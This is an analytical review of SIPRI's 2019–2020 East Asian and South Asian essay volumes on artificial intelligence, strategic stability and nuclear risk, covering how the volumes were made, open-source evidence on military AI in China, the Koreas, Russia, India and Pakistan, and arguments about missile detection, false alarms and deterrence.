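# The East Asian and South Asian Volumes of SIPRI's Project on AI and Nuclear Risk

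## The SIPRI project and how the two volumes were made

The East Asian and South Asian volumes are collections of expert essays on artificial intelligence (AI) and the risk of nuclear war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and arms control from open sources, published them in October 2019 and April 2020, respectively. Lora Saalman (2019), an American specialist on China with a doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing, edited the East Asian volume. Petr Topychkanov (2020), a Russian researcher on nuclear arms control at SIPRI, edited the South Asian one. Both share the title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* with an earlier Euro-Atlantic volume edited by Vincent Boulanin (2019), a French political scientist at SIPRI. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020)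 completed the series that June with the report *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.

Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the project with a two-year grant, one of eight it awarded for work on emerging threats in nuclear security. When SIPRI announced the grant, it said that Boulanin and Saalman would lead the project together. Boulanin wrote no essay for the East Asian or South Asian volume, but he helped run the workshops behind them, and both editors thank him for his comments. In a later press release, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, SIPRI named him as lead author of the final report. SIPRI had promised that report for autumn 2019 but delivered it in June 2020. Carnegie continued to fund SIPRI's research on the subject, including Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear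 Escalation Risk*.

Saalman sets out the project's two questions. One is whether states with nuclear weapons might start racing each other to develop machine learning and autonomy. The other is how such a race would change the way they judge strategic stability and nuclear risk, both inside their own regions and across them. SIPRI worked region by region because it suspected that the answers would differ. Boulanin and colleagues considered the existing literature small, often abstract and largely Western-centric. They hypothesized that the effect of military AI depends on local conditions: the size and quality of the arsenals, how fast each state adopts technology, geography, and how mature the relations between rivals are.

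The Euro-Atlantic volume came out in May 2019 and set the pattern for the two that followed. Its 14 authors worried most that armed forces would overlook the limits of AI. Boulanin lists these limits: a system may fail badly when its task differs slightly from its training, its outputs may be impossible to explain, it can absorb human bias, and an opponent can hack it or feed it false data. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich were more worried about AI in conventional war than in nuclear forces. Horowitz reasoned that a state that feared losing a conventional war sped up by AI, and was unsure it could still retaliate, might prepare to launch on warning or even strike first. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy added that a mistaken belief about an opponent's AI could be enough to provoke a dangerous response.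 The contributors broadly agreed. Boulanin thought the Soviet–US experience of the cold war had shaped their view, and he expected experts from East and South Asia to see the risks differently.

### The shared vocabulary

SIPRI asked contributors to concentrate on two technologies, which Boulanin explains in a primer in the Euro-Atlantic volume. One is machine learning, a way of making software without writing out all the rules by hand. It is hard to define mathematically what distinguishes a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog, but an engineer can give a program many labelled pictures and let it find statistical patterns that separate the two. The method therefore depends on data, and Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency notes in the same volume that many important military problems come with very little. A nuclear missile attack is an extreme case, since none has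 ever happened.

Autonomy is the ability of a machine to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. An autonomous machine doesn't have to use machine learning, because a programmer can write its rules by hand. Boulanin wrote before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and his examples are image recognition, self-driving cars and voice assistants. He limited the discussion to "narrow" AI, meaning software for particular tasks.

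Both later volumes reprint a box of three definitions from the Euro-Atlantic volume. The box defines AI as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems previously solvable only by human thought. It defines strategic stability as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent, whether by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. SIPRI took the wording of the second definition from "The myth of strategic stability", an article by the nuclear-arms analyst Pavel Podvig.

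This confidence is mostly about second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If a state keeps some of its missiles on submarines that nobody can find, an enemy that strikes first will still suffer a nuclear reply. The enemy therefore gains little by striking, and the state can wait in a crisis. If the submarines could be found, the enemy would have more to gain by striking first, and waiting would be riskier for the state. In the final report, Boulanin and colleagues made this explicit by adding two conditions to the definition, that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) and that no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability).

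The box also defines nuclear weapon systems very broadly. Besides warheads and the missiles, aircraft or submarines that deliver them, the term covers early-warning sensors, intelligence and surveillance, and nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems a state relies on to order, use or hold back its nuclear weapons. (Specialists write "NC3" when they include communications.) The definition also includes some non-nuclear weapons that matter for the nuclear balance, such as long-range precision missiles, armed drones and missile defences. This is why so many of the essays are about drones or cyberattacks, with little about warheads.

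Contributors still disagreed about terms despite the common definition. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues in the East Asian volume for a much wider idea of strategic stability that includes conventional forces and technical, behavioural and institutional factors. Topychkanov thinks that the narrow cold-war sense, in which neither side sees a reason to strike first, may still fit South Asia, and that broader post-cold-war versions have limited application there. He also reports that Indian scholars object to the term "South Asia" in nuclear matters because it leaves out China, the threat that concerns them most.

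### From workshop to essay

Each volume grew out of a workshop. SIPRI held the Euro-Atlantic workshop in Stockholm on 22–23 May 2018 and the East Asian one in Beijing on 6–7 September 2018, the latter with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. According to SIPRI, the Beijing workshop drew more than 35 experts with backgrounds in diplomacy, law, technology, the military and academia. Besides Chinese, Japanese and South Korean experts, there were some from India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Saalman co-organised the workshop. By then Saalman was a vice president of the EastWest Institute, according to the institute's *Saalman and McConnell on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk in Beijing*.

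After the panel discussions in Beijing, smaller groups built scenarios in which military AI could endanger strategic stability, then looked for ways to reduce the danger. Because the groups' task was to find risks, the scenarios are better evidence of which dangers specialists consider plausible than of how likely those dangers are. An account of the meeting published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes a consensus among participants that nuclear powers would soon use the new technologies to modernise their strategic weapons.

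SIPRI held the South Asian workshop in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019 with the Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan think tank. SIPRI counted over 30 experts, including some from China, India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and the programme again combined presentations with scenario exercises. That month, a suicide bombing at Pulwama in Indian-administered Kashmir set off an armed crisis between India and Pakistan, which led to an Indian air strike at Balakot in Pakistan. Topychkanov notes that both sides used dual-capable combat aircraft, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

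SIPRI ended the series with a smaller meeting in New York on 8–9 May 2019, which covered all three regions. More than 25 experts discussed confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or test notifications, that make it harder to misread an adversary. By then the regional essays were under way. Saalman describes those in her volume as mostly more developed versions of the Beijing talks, revised to reflect the discussion there. The essays in Topychkanov's volume also began as workshop presentations, given in Colombo. Each volume appeared a little over a year after its workshop.

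### The authors

The East Asian volume has 13 authors: five Chinese, three South Korean, two Japanese, two Russian and one American. The South Asian volume has eight: two Indian, two Sri Lankan, two Russian, one Pakistani and one Dutch. The authors' posts below are as listed in the volumes.

| Author | Country | Post | Subject of essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **East Asian volume** | | | |
| Li Xiang | China | Assistant engineer, China Shipbuilding Information Center | Strategic weapons and arms control |
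| Liu Yangyue | China | Associate professor, National University of Defense Technology | Deterrence in cyberspace |
| Jiang Tianjiao | China | Assistant professor, Shanghai International Studies University | Military AI and warfare |
| Cai Cuihong | China | Professor, Fudan University | Strategic stability |
| Su Fei | China | Researcher, SIPRI | Military AI in the two Koreas |
| Hwang Ji-Hwan | South Korea | Associate professor, University of Seoul | Machine learning in the two Koreas |
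| Hwang Il-Soon, Kim Ji-Sun | South Korea | Professors of nuclear engineering, Seoul National University | Nuclear-powered autonomous weapons |
| Arie Koichi | Japan | Army officer and senior researcher, National Institute for Defense Studies | East Asian security |
| Nishida Michiru | Japan | Head of the Disarmament Unit, Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Arms control |
| Vasily Kashin | Russia | Senior fellow, Higher School of Economics | Military AI in Russia |
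| Vadim Kozyulin | Russia | Project director, PIR Center | Rules for military AI |
| Lora Saalman | United States | SIPRI and EastWest Institute | Chinese hypersonic and unmanned vehicles (two essays) |
| **South Asian volume** | | | |
| Kritika Roy | India | Research analyst, Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses | AI in India's military modernisation |
| Sanatan Kulshrestha | India | Retired rear admiral | Emerging technologies and mass damage |
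| Saima Aman Sial | Pakistan | Senior research officer, Center for International Strategic Studies | Military AI in Pakistan |
| Yanitra Kumaraguru | Sri Lanka | Law lecturer, University of Colombo | A ban on autonomous weapons |
| Malinda Meegoda | Sri Lanka | Research associate, Lakshman Kadirgamar Institute | Confidence-building measures |
| Dmitry Stefanovich | Russia | Research fellow, Primakov Institute | AI in Russian strategic weapons |
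| Petr Topychkanov | Russia | Senior researcher, SIPRI | Strategic stability in South Asia |
| Maaike Verbruggen | Netherlands | Doctoral researcher, Vrije Universiteit Brussel | Military AI in the United States and Europe |

The coverage is uneven. Saalman wrote both essays on Chinese weapon platforms, using Chinese publications, while her Chinese colleagues wrote about cyberspace, arms control and deterrence. In the South Asian volume, only three of the eight authors come from India or Pakistan, and Sial is the only Pakistani. The volume has no Chinese author, although Chinese experts came to Colombo and India plans its deterrent with China in mind. It therefore includes Indian views of the China–India relationship but no Chinese response.

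### What invited essays can show

An essay of this sort is good evidence of how an informed person in a country reasons, which is useful because governments publish so little on the subject. The author has to explain what they fear an opponent could do, and why, and how their own side might respond. A reader can compare this reasoning with that of an author from the rival state.

It is much weaker evidence of policy. Saalman and Topychkanov both state that the authors' views are their own, and Saalman's disclaimer also covers every organisation that employs them. But some of those employers are ministries and armed forces, and serving officials still have to be somewhat cautious when they write in a personal capacity. Saalman noticed that the Japanese experts kept to arms control in general and to relations among China, Russia and the United States. She thought this understandable given their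 military and official positions, but it left Japan's own use of military AI unclear. Topychkanov describes a similar habit in India and Pakistan, where researchers generally avoid writing about possible nuclear use, or failures of nuclear safety and security, in their own country because they may seem to be exposing its vulnerabilities. An author's silence about a danger at home is therefore weak evidence that he thinks it small.

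Readers also can't tell from the essays how common a view is, because SIPRI and its partners chose whom to invite, and some of those guests agreed to write. When five Chinese authors share a worry, that is a reason to take it seriously, but they are not a representative sample of Chinese strategists. There is only one Pakistani author, so the essays can't show whether Pakistani authors agree with one another. Saalman's concluding chapter includes remarks from more workshop participants, but she attributes them to "US participants" or "Chinese participants", without names or numbers. The same small SIPRI team also supplied the questions and definitions and ran the meetings, which may explain some of the agreement between the volumes.

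The project could not examine classified programmes at all. In SIPRI's press release, Boulanin said that answers about when and how states would adopt AI for nuclear purposes could "only be speculative", because the states had not been transparent. The problem is greatest for North Korea, which had no author in the project, and SIPRI lists no North Korean participant at any of the four workshops. Hwang Ji-Hwan, a South Korean, and Su Fei, a Chinese researcher at SIPRI, wrote the two accounts of its AI research from outside the country. Hwang warns that a lack of transparency in both North and South Korea hides the military intent behind such research.

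## What open sources showed about military AI in the two regions

Because governments published so little, the contributors pieced together descriptions of actual programmes from engineering papers, ministry announcements, company publicity and news reports. Far more of this material was available for some countries than for others. Saalman had thousands of Chinese papers to choose from, while for Pakistan, Sial had a few official statements and what she had seen on her own visits.

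### China

Saalman wrote the most heavily documented essays in either volume. For the first, she reviewed more than 300 articles from Chinese universities and military institutes, building on a database of 3,000 Chinese-language papers about AI and hypersonic weapons. She studied the use of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind much of modern machine learning, in hypersonic glide vehicles. A rocket releases such a vehicle at the upper edge of the atmosphere, and the vehicle then glides towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound, carrying a nuclear or conventional warhead. Because it can turn on the way, missile defences find it much harder to calculate where to meet it than they do with an ordinary warhead, which falls along a predictable arc.

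Glide vehicles are also hard to steer. A flight controller relies on a mathematical model of how the vehicle responds to each correction, but at these speeds the forces on the vehicle change quickly and engineers know them only roughly. In several of the Chinese papers, a neural network compensates for the model's errors. Others look at how gliders could fly in formation and coordinate their guidance.

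Saalman found that Chinese authors had at first mostly described foreign weapons and how to counter them, but that within about ten years, by 2019, they were developing their own control methods, often with colleagues at other institutions. One paper had authors from a naval aviation university, a civilian university and a state shipbuilder, and three researchers in Nanjing wrote another with a Chinese colleague at the University of Virginia. Engineers from the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, also took part. Among the hundreds of papers, Saalman found only one that focused on intercepting glide vehicles. She concluded that China was turning towards a more offensive stance, whatever its official doctrine, and warned against assuming that its gliders would carry only conventional warheads.

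Saalman's finding about the research is convincing, but the conclusions she draws from it about weapons and strategy are less so. A paper on flight control usually reports a simulation, and many simulated controllers never fly. Saalman cites an American article from 1991 that already discussed neural networks for weapons as a high-risk, high-payoff gamble. The single paper on interception doesn't tell us much either, because a search for work on neural networks in glide vehicles will mostly find research aimed at making the vehicles succeed, while research on stopping them may appear under other keywords or stay secret. Saalman does not explain how she selected the 300 articles.

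Her evidence about range is weaker still. She argued that China was aiming beyond its own region, partly because over a third of the recent papers dealt with "near-space" vehicles and some with "global approximation". But near space is a band of altitude that short-range gliders also fly through. In control engineering, "global approximation" normally refers to how well a neural network can match a mathematical function across all its inputs, not to how far a missile flies.

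For her other essay, on unmanned vehicles, Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese technical and strategic texts. Much of what she found was fairly mundane, such as detecting faults, running training simulations and processing sensor data. She thought none of this was necessarily destabilizing, and that better reconnaissance might even make China feel more secure. She was more worried about swarms of drones that could track or intercept American ships and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons. She also took seriously allegations that China was considering launch on warning, which means firing missiles once sensors indicate an attack but before it lands.

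The technical texts contained almost no discussion of keeping a human in the loop. Saalman saw this as a gap in Chinese thinking. It may be one, but engineers who write about drone data links would not decide the matter. Her most specific claim about hardware came from news reports. Lin Yang, a director at the Shenyang Institute of Automation, had reportedly confirmed that China was developing extra-large underwater drones, and a classified programme called the 912 Project was reportedly due to produce new military underwater robots by 2021.

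More recent sources support the broad picture. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military, in an extract carried by Small Wars Journal (2025), describes China as still accelerating its work on military AI and hypersonic missiles. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlighted the report's figures for the DF-27 missile. Its range of 5,000–8,000 kilometres is enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental United States, and it can attack both ships and land targets. So Saalman was right that China would not stop at regional ranges, even if the phrases she relied on were poor evidence for it. However, Erickson classes the DF-27 as a ballistic missile and mentions neither a glide vehicle nor AI in its guidance. It is still unclear whether the neural networks in the papers ever reached a deployed glider.

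The newest evidence concerns language models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported in November 2026 that the Chinese military had sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees also found such models in training exercises for cyberattacks, in software development on isolated networks and in medical record-keeping. The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI in the United States, so they have a reason to stress its military links. But they cite procurement records, which are much stronger evidence of use than a journal article because they show that the armed forces wanted to buy something. A request for servers still doesn't show that the finished system works.

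Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes. This complicates Saalman's account of a shift from foreign work to home-grown models, since a country can evidently use both.

Political support for military AI remains strong in China. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The word "gradually" suggests that he considered the system unfinished. None of these reports describes the use of AI in China's nuclear command and control.

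### The Koreas and Japan

For the other countries, the two volumes record what specialists could establish in 2019 and early 2020. They are not a reliable guide to what those armed forces have today.

Hwang Ji-Hwan thought that South Korea would eventually benefit from its strong information technology industry, but that its military use of machine learning had barely begun. He blamed low investment, a shortage of data, poor cooperation between the armed forces and industry, and slow bureaucracy. South Korea had nothing to match Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with machine learning. Its smaller projects included an unmanned combat vehicle for reconnaissance and two software systems, one state-funded and one private, that might help commanders process information.

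Su Fei found more activity, much of it new. The South Korean army opened an AI research centre at the start of 2019. A year earlier, the technical university KAIST and the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems had agreed to collaborate on navigation for large underwater drones, command systems, pilot training and object tracking. The army had also announced a drone unit called Dronebot Jeontudan. Its main task would be to watch North Korea's nuclear and missile sites, and in a war it could attack in swarms, so it bears more directly on nuclear risk than the other projects. Su and Hwang relied largely on ministry documents, company announcements and press reports, which are decent evidence of what South Korea intended in 2019 but little evidence of performance. The two accounts are compatible, because a country can open several research centres before they produce much.

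Most of the North Korean evidence is civilian. Hwang lists a program that plays the board game go, a speech-recognition system from Kim Il Sung University, software for recognizing faces and fingerprints, and a translation program. The university's journal had published an article on recognizing speech with a deep belief network, an early kind of neural network. Hwang judged that the article imitated foreign research, especially that of the Canadian academic Geoffrey Hinton, and that North Korea was well behind South Korea.

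Su read other papers from the same university, on detecting intruders in computer networks and on helping robots avoid obstacles. She reasoned that the robotics research could improve North Korean drones. That is plausible, but turning a paper about a robot's camera into a weapon would take much more work, and one North Korean drone found in the South in 2017 lacked even an automatic landing system. A 2016 report for the UN Security Council estimated that North Korea had 300 drones, and a year later South Korean experts put the number at 1,000.

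Both authors thought North Korea was likely to use AI in cyber operations, since it already had a record of carrying them out. It was allegedly behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures and the 2017 WannaCry malware, which affected over 150 countries. But neither author documents a North Korean cyberattack that used AI, and the network-security paper that Su cites is about defence. Su thought sanctions and technical limits made a nuclear-armed drone unlikely in the near future. Su also thought AI had so far had little effect on nuclear risk on the Korean peninsula.

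No comparable chapter covers Japan. Li Xiang listed it among the countries developing military AI but gave no details. Saalman said she could not tell why the Japanese experts were silent about their own country. They might have been preoccupied with whether the United States would still protect Japan with its nuclear weapons, or Japan might have been keeping its programmes quiet, or it might have had little to describe. She left the question for further research.

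### Russia

Russia appears in both volumes. Vasily Kashin explains that its economy was less than a fifth the size of China's or the United States', so it had to concentrate on a few technologies, including AI. Its missile forces already used a small robotic vehicle, the Nerekhta, to guard nuclear weapons against saboteurs. An unmanned light tank, the Uran-9, had done less well in combat because its operators could not see enough of its surroundings.

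Dmitry Stefanovich wrote that the missile forces also used elements of AI to support human decisions. "AI" is a broad term here, since the forces' encyclopaedia includes systems that reason from stored expert knowledge, a much older technique than machine learning. The research he cites in most detail is modest. It consists of a mathematical model for supplying mobile missile units and a neural network that predicts how long equipment will last. The network's developers had tested it only on non-military equipment.

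The two Russians, Kashin and Stefanovich, describe the purpose of the Poseidon differently. The Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone with intercontinental range, and it needs a good deal of autonomy because radio signals may not reach it under water. Kashin says one of its missions is to deliver a nuclear weapon, to strengthen Russia's ability to retaliate. Stefanovich calls nuclear delivery a "popular belief" and suggests that the Poseidon might instead gather information or lay mines. Both could be right if it has several missions, but Saalman thought Russia had been fairly explicit that it would carry a nuclear weapon, and Stefanovich gives no source for the alternatives.

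### India and Pakistan

India's main institution for military AI was the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), a laboratory of the government's Defence Research and Development Organisation. Kritika Roy describes its work on software that combines battlefield data for commanders, on image recognition for finding targets, and on robots that climb walls, move like snakes or inspect parts of India's Tejas combat aircraft. Sanatan Kulshrestha also lists data-mining tools and route-planning software for mobile robots. He proposed robotic sentries for India's disputed borders, but his examples are two existing South Korean models and a Russian one still under development.

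Much of this information comes from the laboratory's parent organisation or from Indian defence magazines. It shows what CAIR was working on, but the products listed may not have been in service. Topychkanov points out that CAIR had worked on military uses of AI for at least two decades, yet neither Indian author could name a CAIR product directly connected to nuclear forces.

In June 2018 a Ministry of Defence task force recommended that India become "a significant power of AI in defence" and listed nuclear warfare among the relevant areas. It also urged the ministry to work with start-ups and commercial companies. Roy thought the civilian sector already had expertise the armed forces could borrow, at least for simpler tasks. But she saw no clear sign that India would put machine learning into its most critical weapons. She expected this to take many years and probably "another revolution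 in AI", because Indian procurement is risk-averse and slow to adopt new technology.

AI has advanced enormously since Roy wrote, but that does not necessarily meet her condition. More capable models alone do not make a ministry buy faster, or remove the problems of reliability and control that Topychkanov gave as another reason for Indian caution.

Saima Aman Sial gives the Strategic Command and Control Support System as an example from Pakistan. She quotes Mansoor Ahmed's 2016 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which refers to official statements. Ahmed described the system as "fully automated" and wrote that it lets decision makers at Pakistan's National Command Center follow the state of all strategic assets around the clock. The system does not launch weapons, and Sial expected Pakistan's political leaders to keep the decision to launch for themselves, even with very little time to react.

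Topychkanov counts the system among those "enabled by AI", but the passage Sial quotes does not mention AI or suggest machine learning. Ordinary software can collect reports and update a display automatically. Topychkanov concedes that outsiders cannot determine how much AI the system contains or who developed it. Sial's other example is more modest but better supported. On visits to the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, she saw fingerprint, retina and face recognition used to control entry.

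Topychkanov calls India's advances in military AI "modest" because its known projects were mostly unfinished, had no clear link to nuclear weapons and fell far short of American, Russian and Chinese programmes. He calls Pakistan's "even less visible", which describes what outsiders could see rather than what Pakistan had achieved. Indian state and independent media reported enough to give a sense of the country's military AI, but researchers on Pakistan had to rely on indirect signs and could not tell a small programme from a well-hidden one. Topychkanov blames a lack of money and inefficient state industries for the slow progress of both countries. That explanation is better supported for India, where outsiders could at least see projects running late.

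## How the authors argued that AI could weaken or support deterrence

Much of the reasoning in the two volumes is about two ways a military AI system can affect nuclear deterrence without controlling any nuclear weapons. It might help one side find the other's missiles, or it might mislead the people who have to decide whether an attack has begun.

### Finding China's missiles

Li Xiang argues most directly that AI could weaken deterrence. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so it relies on mobile missiles that it can hide. An American president could not be sure of destroying all of them, and China could strike back with any that survived. China's deterrent depends on this doubt, which Li calls "first-strike uncertainty".

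AI is good at recognising objects in still images, so it could help American analysts learn more from satellite and drone pictures. Li fears they would work out the rules China follows in deploying its launchers, the routes the launchers take and where they fire from. An American first strike would then look more likely to succeed, and China would respond by putting its missiles on higher alert. In a crisis, both sides would be inclined to strike first, since an American strike might succeed and China might lose its arsenal if it waited.

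Li cites a 2017 University of Missouri experiment as evidence that this had begun. He writes that a model trained on 2,200 satellite images found Chinese surface-to-air missile positions in 42 minutes with about 90 per cent accuracy, and that a person would have needed nearly 60 hours. He adds that the model had trouble with camouflaged positions.

The original paper, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), reports that a computer first spent about 13 hours processing images of 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China and picked out roughly 2,100 possible missile sites. The 42 minutes was the average time that four people with no experience of satellite imagery then took to look through these candidates. Three more experienced students had needed about 60 hours to search the area by eye. A follow-up paper,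 *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), also calls the 42-minute search "machine-assisted".

The 90 per cent figure reflects both missed sites and false finds, and people got about the same score without the computer. AI therefore made the search much faster, but no more accurate. The area had only 16 real sites. The model identified one of them with over 99.9 per cent confidence, but a later filtering step removed it as an isolated detection, so nobody using the system saw it.

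One of Li's mistakes makes his case look weaker than it is. The 2,200 images came from around the world, and the model that searched south-eastern China was trained on only 94 Chinese sites. Marcum and colleagues enlarged this set by rotating, mirroring and shifting the pictures. If fewer than 100 examples are enough, a shortage of pictures of nuclear launchers may not protect China for long.

However, an air-defence site is much easier to find than a mobile nuclear launcher. It typically has four to six launch pads arranged around a command post, often with connecting roads and earth walls. This layout stays in place for years, so even an old photograph can show where the site is. Marcum and colleagues counted a site even when they could see no missiles there, because the missile vehicles come and go. The 2020 follow-up added detectors for missiles and launch vehicles, but used them to help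 confirm the surrounding site. A mobile nuclear missile may be hidden in a tunnel or forest, and even if a satellite photographs it, it may move before an attacker's weapon arrives.

The attacker also has to find nearly all the launchers. If it finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of finding all *n* is *p* to the power *n*. The best searchers in the Missouri experiment found 15 of the 16 sites, or 94 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 54 per cent chance of finding all of 10 launchers, but only about a 5 per cent chance of finding all of 50. If its success rate rose to 99 per cent, its chance of finding all 50 would be about 61 per cent. Real searches are not independent, which can support Li's argument. If the United States discovered the rule behind China's movements, it could find many launchers at once, though it would still have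 to destroy them.

Li is right that better detection could matter a great deal and that it would most endanger a small arsenal, but his claim that it would "eliminate" first-strike uncertainty is much too strong. Li himself suggests that China use AI for camouflage, decoys and planning routes that avoid satellites. If concealment improves as quickly as detection, nuclear forces would not become easier to find, and the rest of his argument would not follow.

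He sees a similar contest at sea, where AI could help a navy recognise a submarine by its sound but could also help make submarines quieter. In a conventional war, the ability to tell submarines apart might also make a navy less likely to sink one carrying nuclear missiles by mistake.

Later work supports part of this argument. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. They think China is probably building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. Li described the same fear, but China can respond by building more launchers rather than only raise its alert level. In the calculation above, going from 50 to 100 launchers would cut the chance of finding them all from 61 to 37 per cent, even for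 a searcher with a 99 per cent chance of finding each one.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

Saalman thinks that American analysts often worry about a false positive, a warning of an attack that is not happening, while Chinese analysts worry more about a false negative, their systems failing to detect a real one. The Chinese analysts have in mind a fast, stealthy strike with precise conventional weapons, like those the United States was developing under its Conventional Prompt Global Strike programme. Saalman finds the same fear in Russia.

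A country that expects to miss an attack has reasons to automate, because software can combine readings from many sensors and shorten the time between a warning and a response. Saalman notes that China's 2015 military strategy called for "rapid response". The phrase was gone from the 2019 version, but she still found the idea in Chinese technical writing. She warns that trying to avoid false negatives could produce false positives.

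The trade-off appears in a simple detector that sounds an alarm when a signal passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real attacks but also causes more false alarms from sunlight, debris and sensor noise. Because attacks are so rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector is very good. Suppose it never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, about half of the alarms are real, and an officer will find it much harder to dismiss one.

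The best-known false positive happened on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false, because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed them. The system had registered reflected sunlight as launches. Li cites the incident to argue that people must keep final control over nuclear weapons, though he admits that human judgement is not always reliable either.

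Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly argue that AI, at least for now, cannot doubt its instructions or weigh the moral consequences of escalation. A programmer could, however, have written Petrov's reasons into the software, so that it distrusted a very small attack and waited for radar confirmation. But someone would have had to think of those reasons beforehand, and the next false alarm may look quite different.

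Better technology can also reduce both errors at once. Cai Cuihong lists early warning among the uses of AI that might lower the risk of an accidental launch, and Nishida Michiru says an AI adviser that leaders trust might also lower it. These benefits are plausible if the extra information is accurate and leaders use it to take more time, but a government that fears losing its missiles may use it to act sooner.

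Vadim Kozyulin expects this second outcome. Under what he calls "strategic time pressure", faster analysis leads armed forces to hand one task after another to machines because people can no longer keep up. He compares it to stock trading, where people set priorities and programs make thousands of trades a day. In his version of a future command post, AI prepares the options and an officer only picks one and presses start, so the officer formally keeps control but may have no time to use it.

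The danger of a false warning depends heavily on how ready the weapons are to launch. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Russia and the United States keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would leave more time for someone to find the error. The alert level in Li's chain therefore matters a great deal, because false alarms would also become more dangerous if China raised it.

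### Help for the weak, or for the strong?

Saalman found a paradox in East Asian thinking. Weaker states hope that AI will be an equaliser. For example, cheap swarms of drones might threaten expensive American ships and aircraft. But the same states fear that AI will embolden stronger opponents, perhaps enough to try a disarming strike. Both the hope and the fear give weaker states a reason to invest in AI, even if they would prefer that nobody had it.

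AI could help the weaker country in some kinds of conflict and the stronger one in others. Cheap drones may help a weak country wear down a strong one near its own coast. Hunting for hidden missiles takes satellites, aircraft and accurate weapons, which the strong country is more likely to have. Li makes a similar distinction about cyberspace, where he expects instability if only one power can use AI to trace and block attacks, but mutual deterrence if its rival can too.

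Jiang Tianjiao is more doubtful, and thinks people have probably exaggerated AI's strategic effects. He accepts that AI could help locate an opponent's forces and that unmanned weapons could make governments more willing to fight. But he argues that although AI may help to defeat an opponent, deterrence depends on persuading one, and that history, culture, bureaucratic rivalry and personal biases all affect how leaders decide.

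The United States promises to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, an arrangement known as extended deterrence. The Japanese officer Arie Koichi thinks AI could undermine it by making war between the nuclear powers more likely. North Korea has a modest number of missiles and might use them for fear of losing them. AI-assisted missile defence could stop North Korean missiles more efficiently, but it might also convince China and Russia that their own missiles would no longer get through.

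Arie also says that an AI adviser working as intended might still recommend nuclear use if that looked like the way to win a conventional confrontation.

He does not explain step by step why the American promise would weaken. It might instead become more believable if AI made the United States better at destroying enemy missiles, because defending an ally would then be less risky. But the same ability would frighten China and North Korea, which could make the region more dangerous for Japan.

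### Cai's "complex strategic stability"

Cai calls her wider idea of stability "complex strategic stability". It covers economic ties, political relations and many more countries, as well as conventional forces. In her view, nuclear weapons protect a country's territory against large-scale attack but do little for its other interests. She then describes five ways AI could affect this wider balance.

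| Effect of AI | An example from Cai's essay |
|---|---|
| Empowering nuclear weapons | AI tracks missiles more accurately, which could build trust, but a flaw or a hack could set off a war |
| Enhancing conventional forces | A command system handles several operations at once and proposes plans too complex for people |
| Penetrating the whole of national power | Developing countries catch up with new technology within a year or two, which favours a balance among several powers |
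| Creating behavioural risk | Someone hacks a reconnaissance drone, it crashes, and the other side takes this for an attack |
| Causing psychological anxiety | Fear of falling behind makes a government pursue superiority instead of stability |

Cai sees both good and bad sides to several of these effects, though she concludes that AI will do harm in most cases. Her list helps readers notice dangers that a count of warheads would leave out, such as the hacked drone. But it is very hard to test as a theory, because almost any event can count as evidence for or against it if public services, industrial growth and diplomatic status all belong to strategic stability. Cai also gives no rule for adding the effects together.

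One could test some of Cai's separate claims, such as whether countries catch up faster or whether losing a drone leads to a milder or harsher response than losing a crewed aircraft. Cai also repeats a forecast for 2040 from a 2018 RAND Corporation report. In one passage she says AI is "likely" to break down the nuclear balance by then, but in another she says only that it "may", which is a much weaker prediction. Under the narrower definition, stability depends on whether either side has a reason to strike first. That is also hard to measure, but analysts at least know what to look for.

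### India, Pakistan and China

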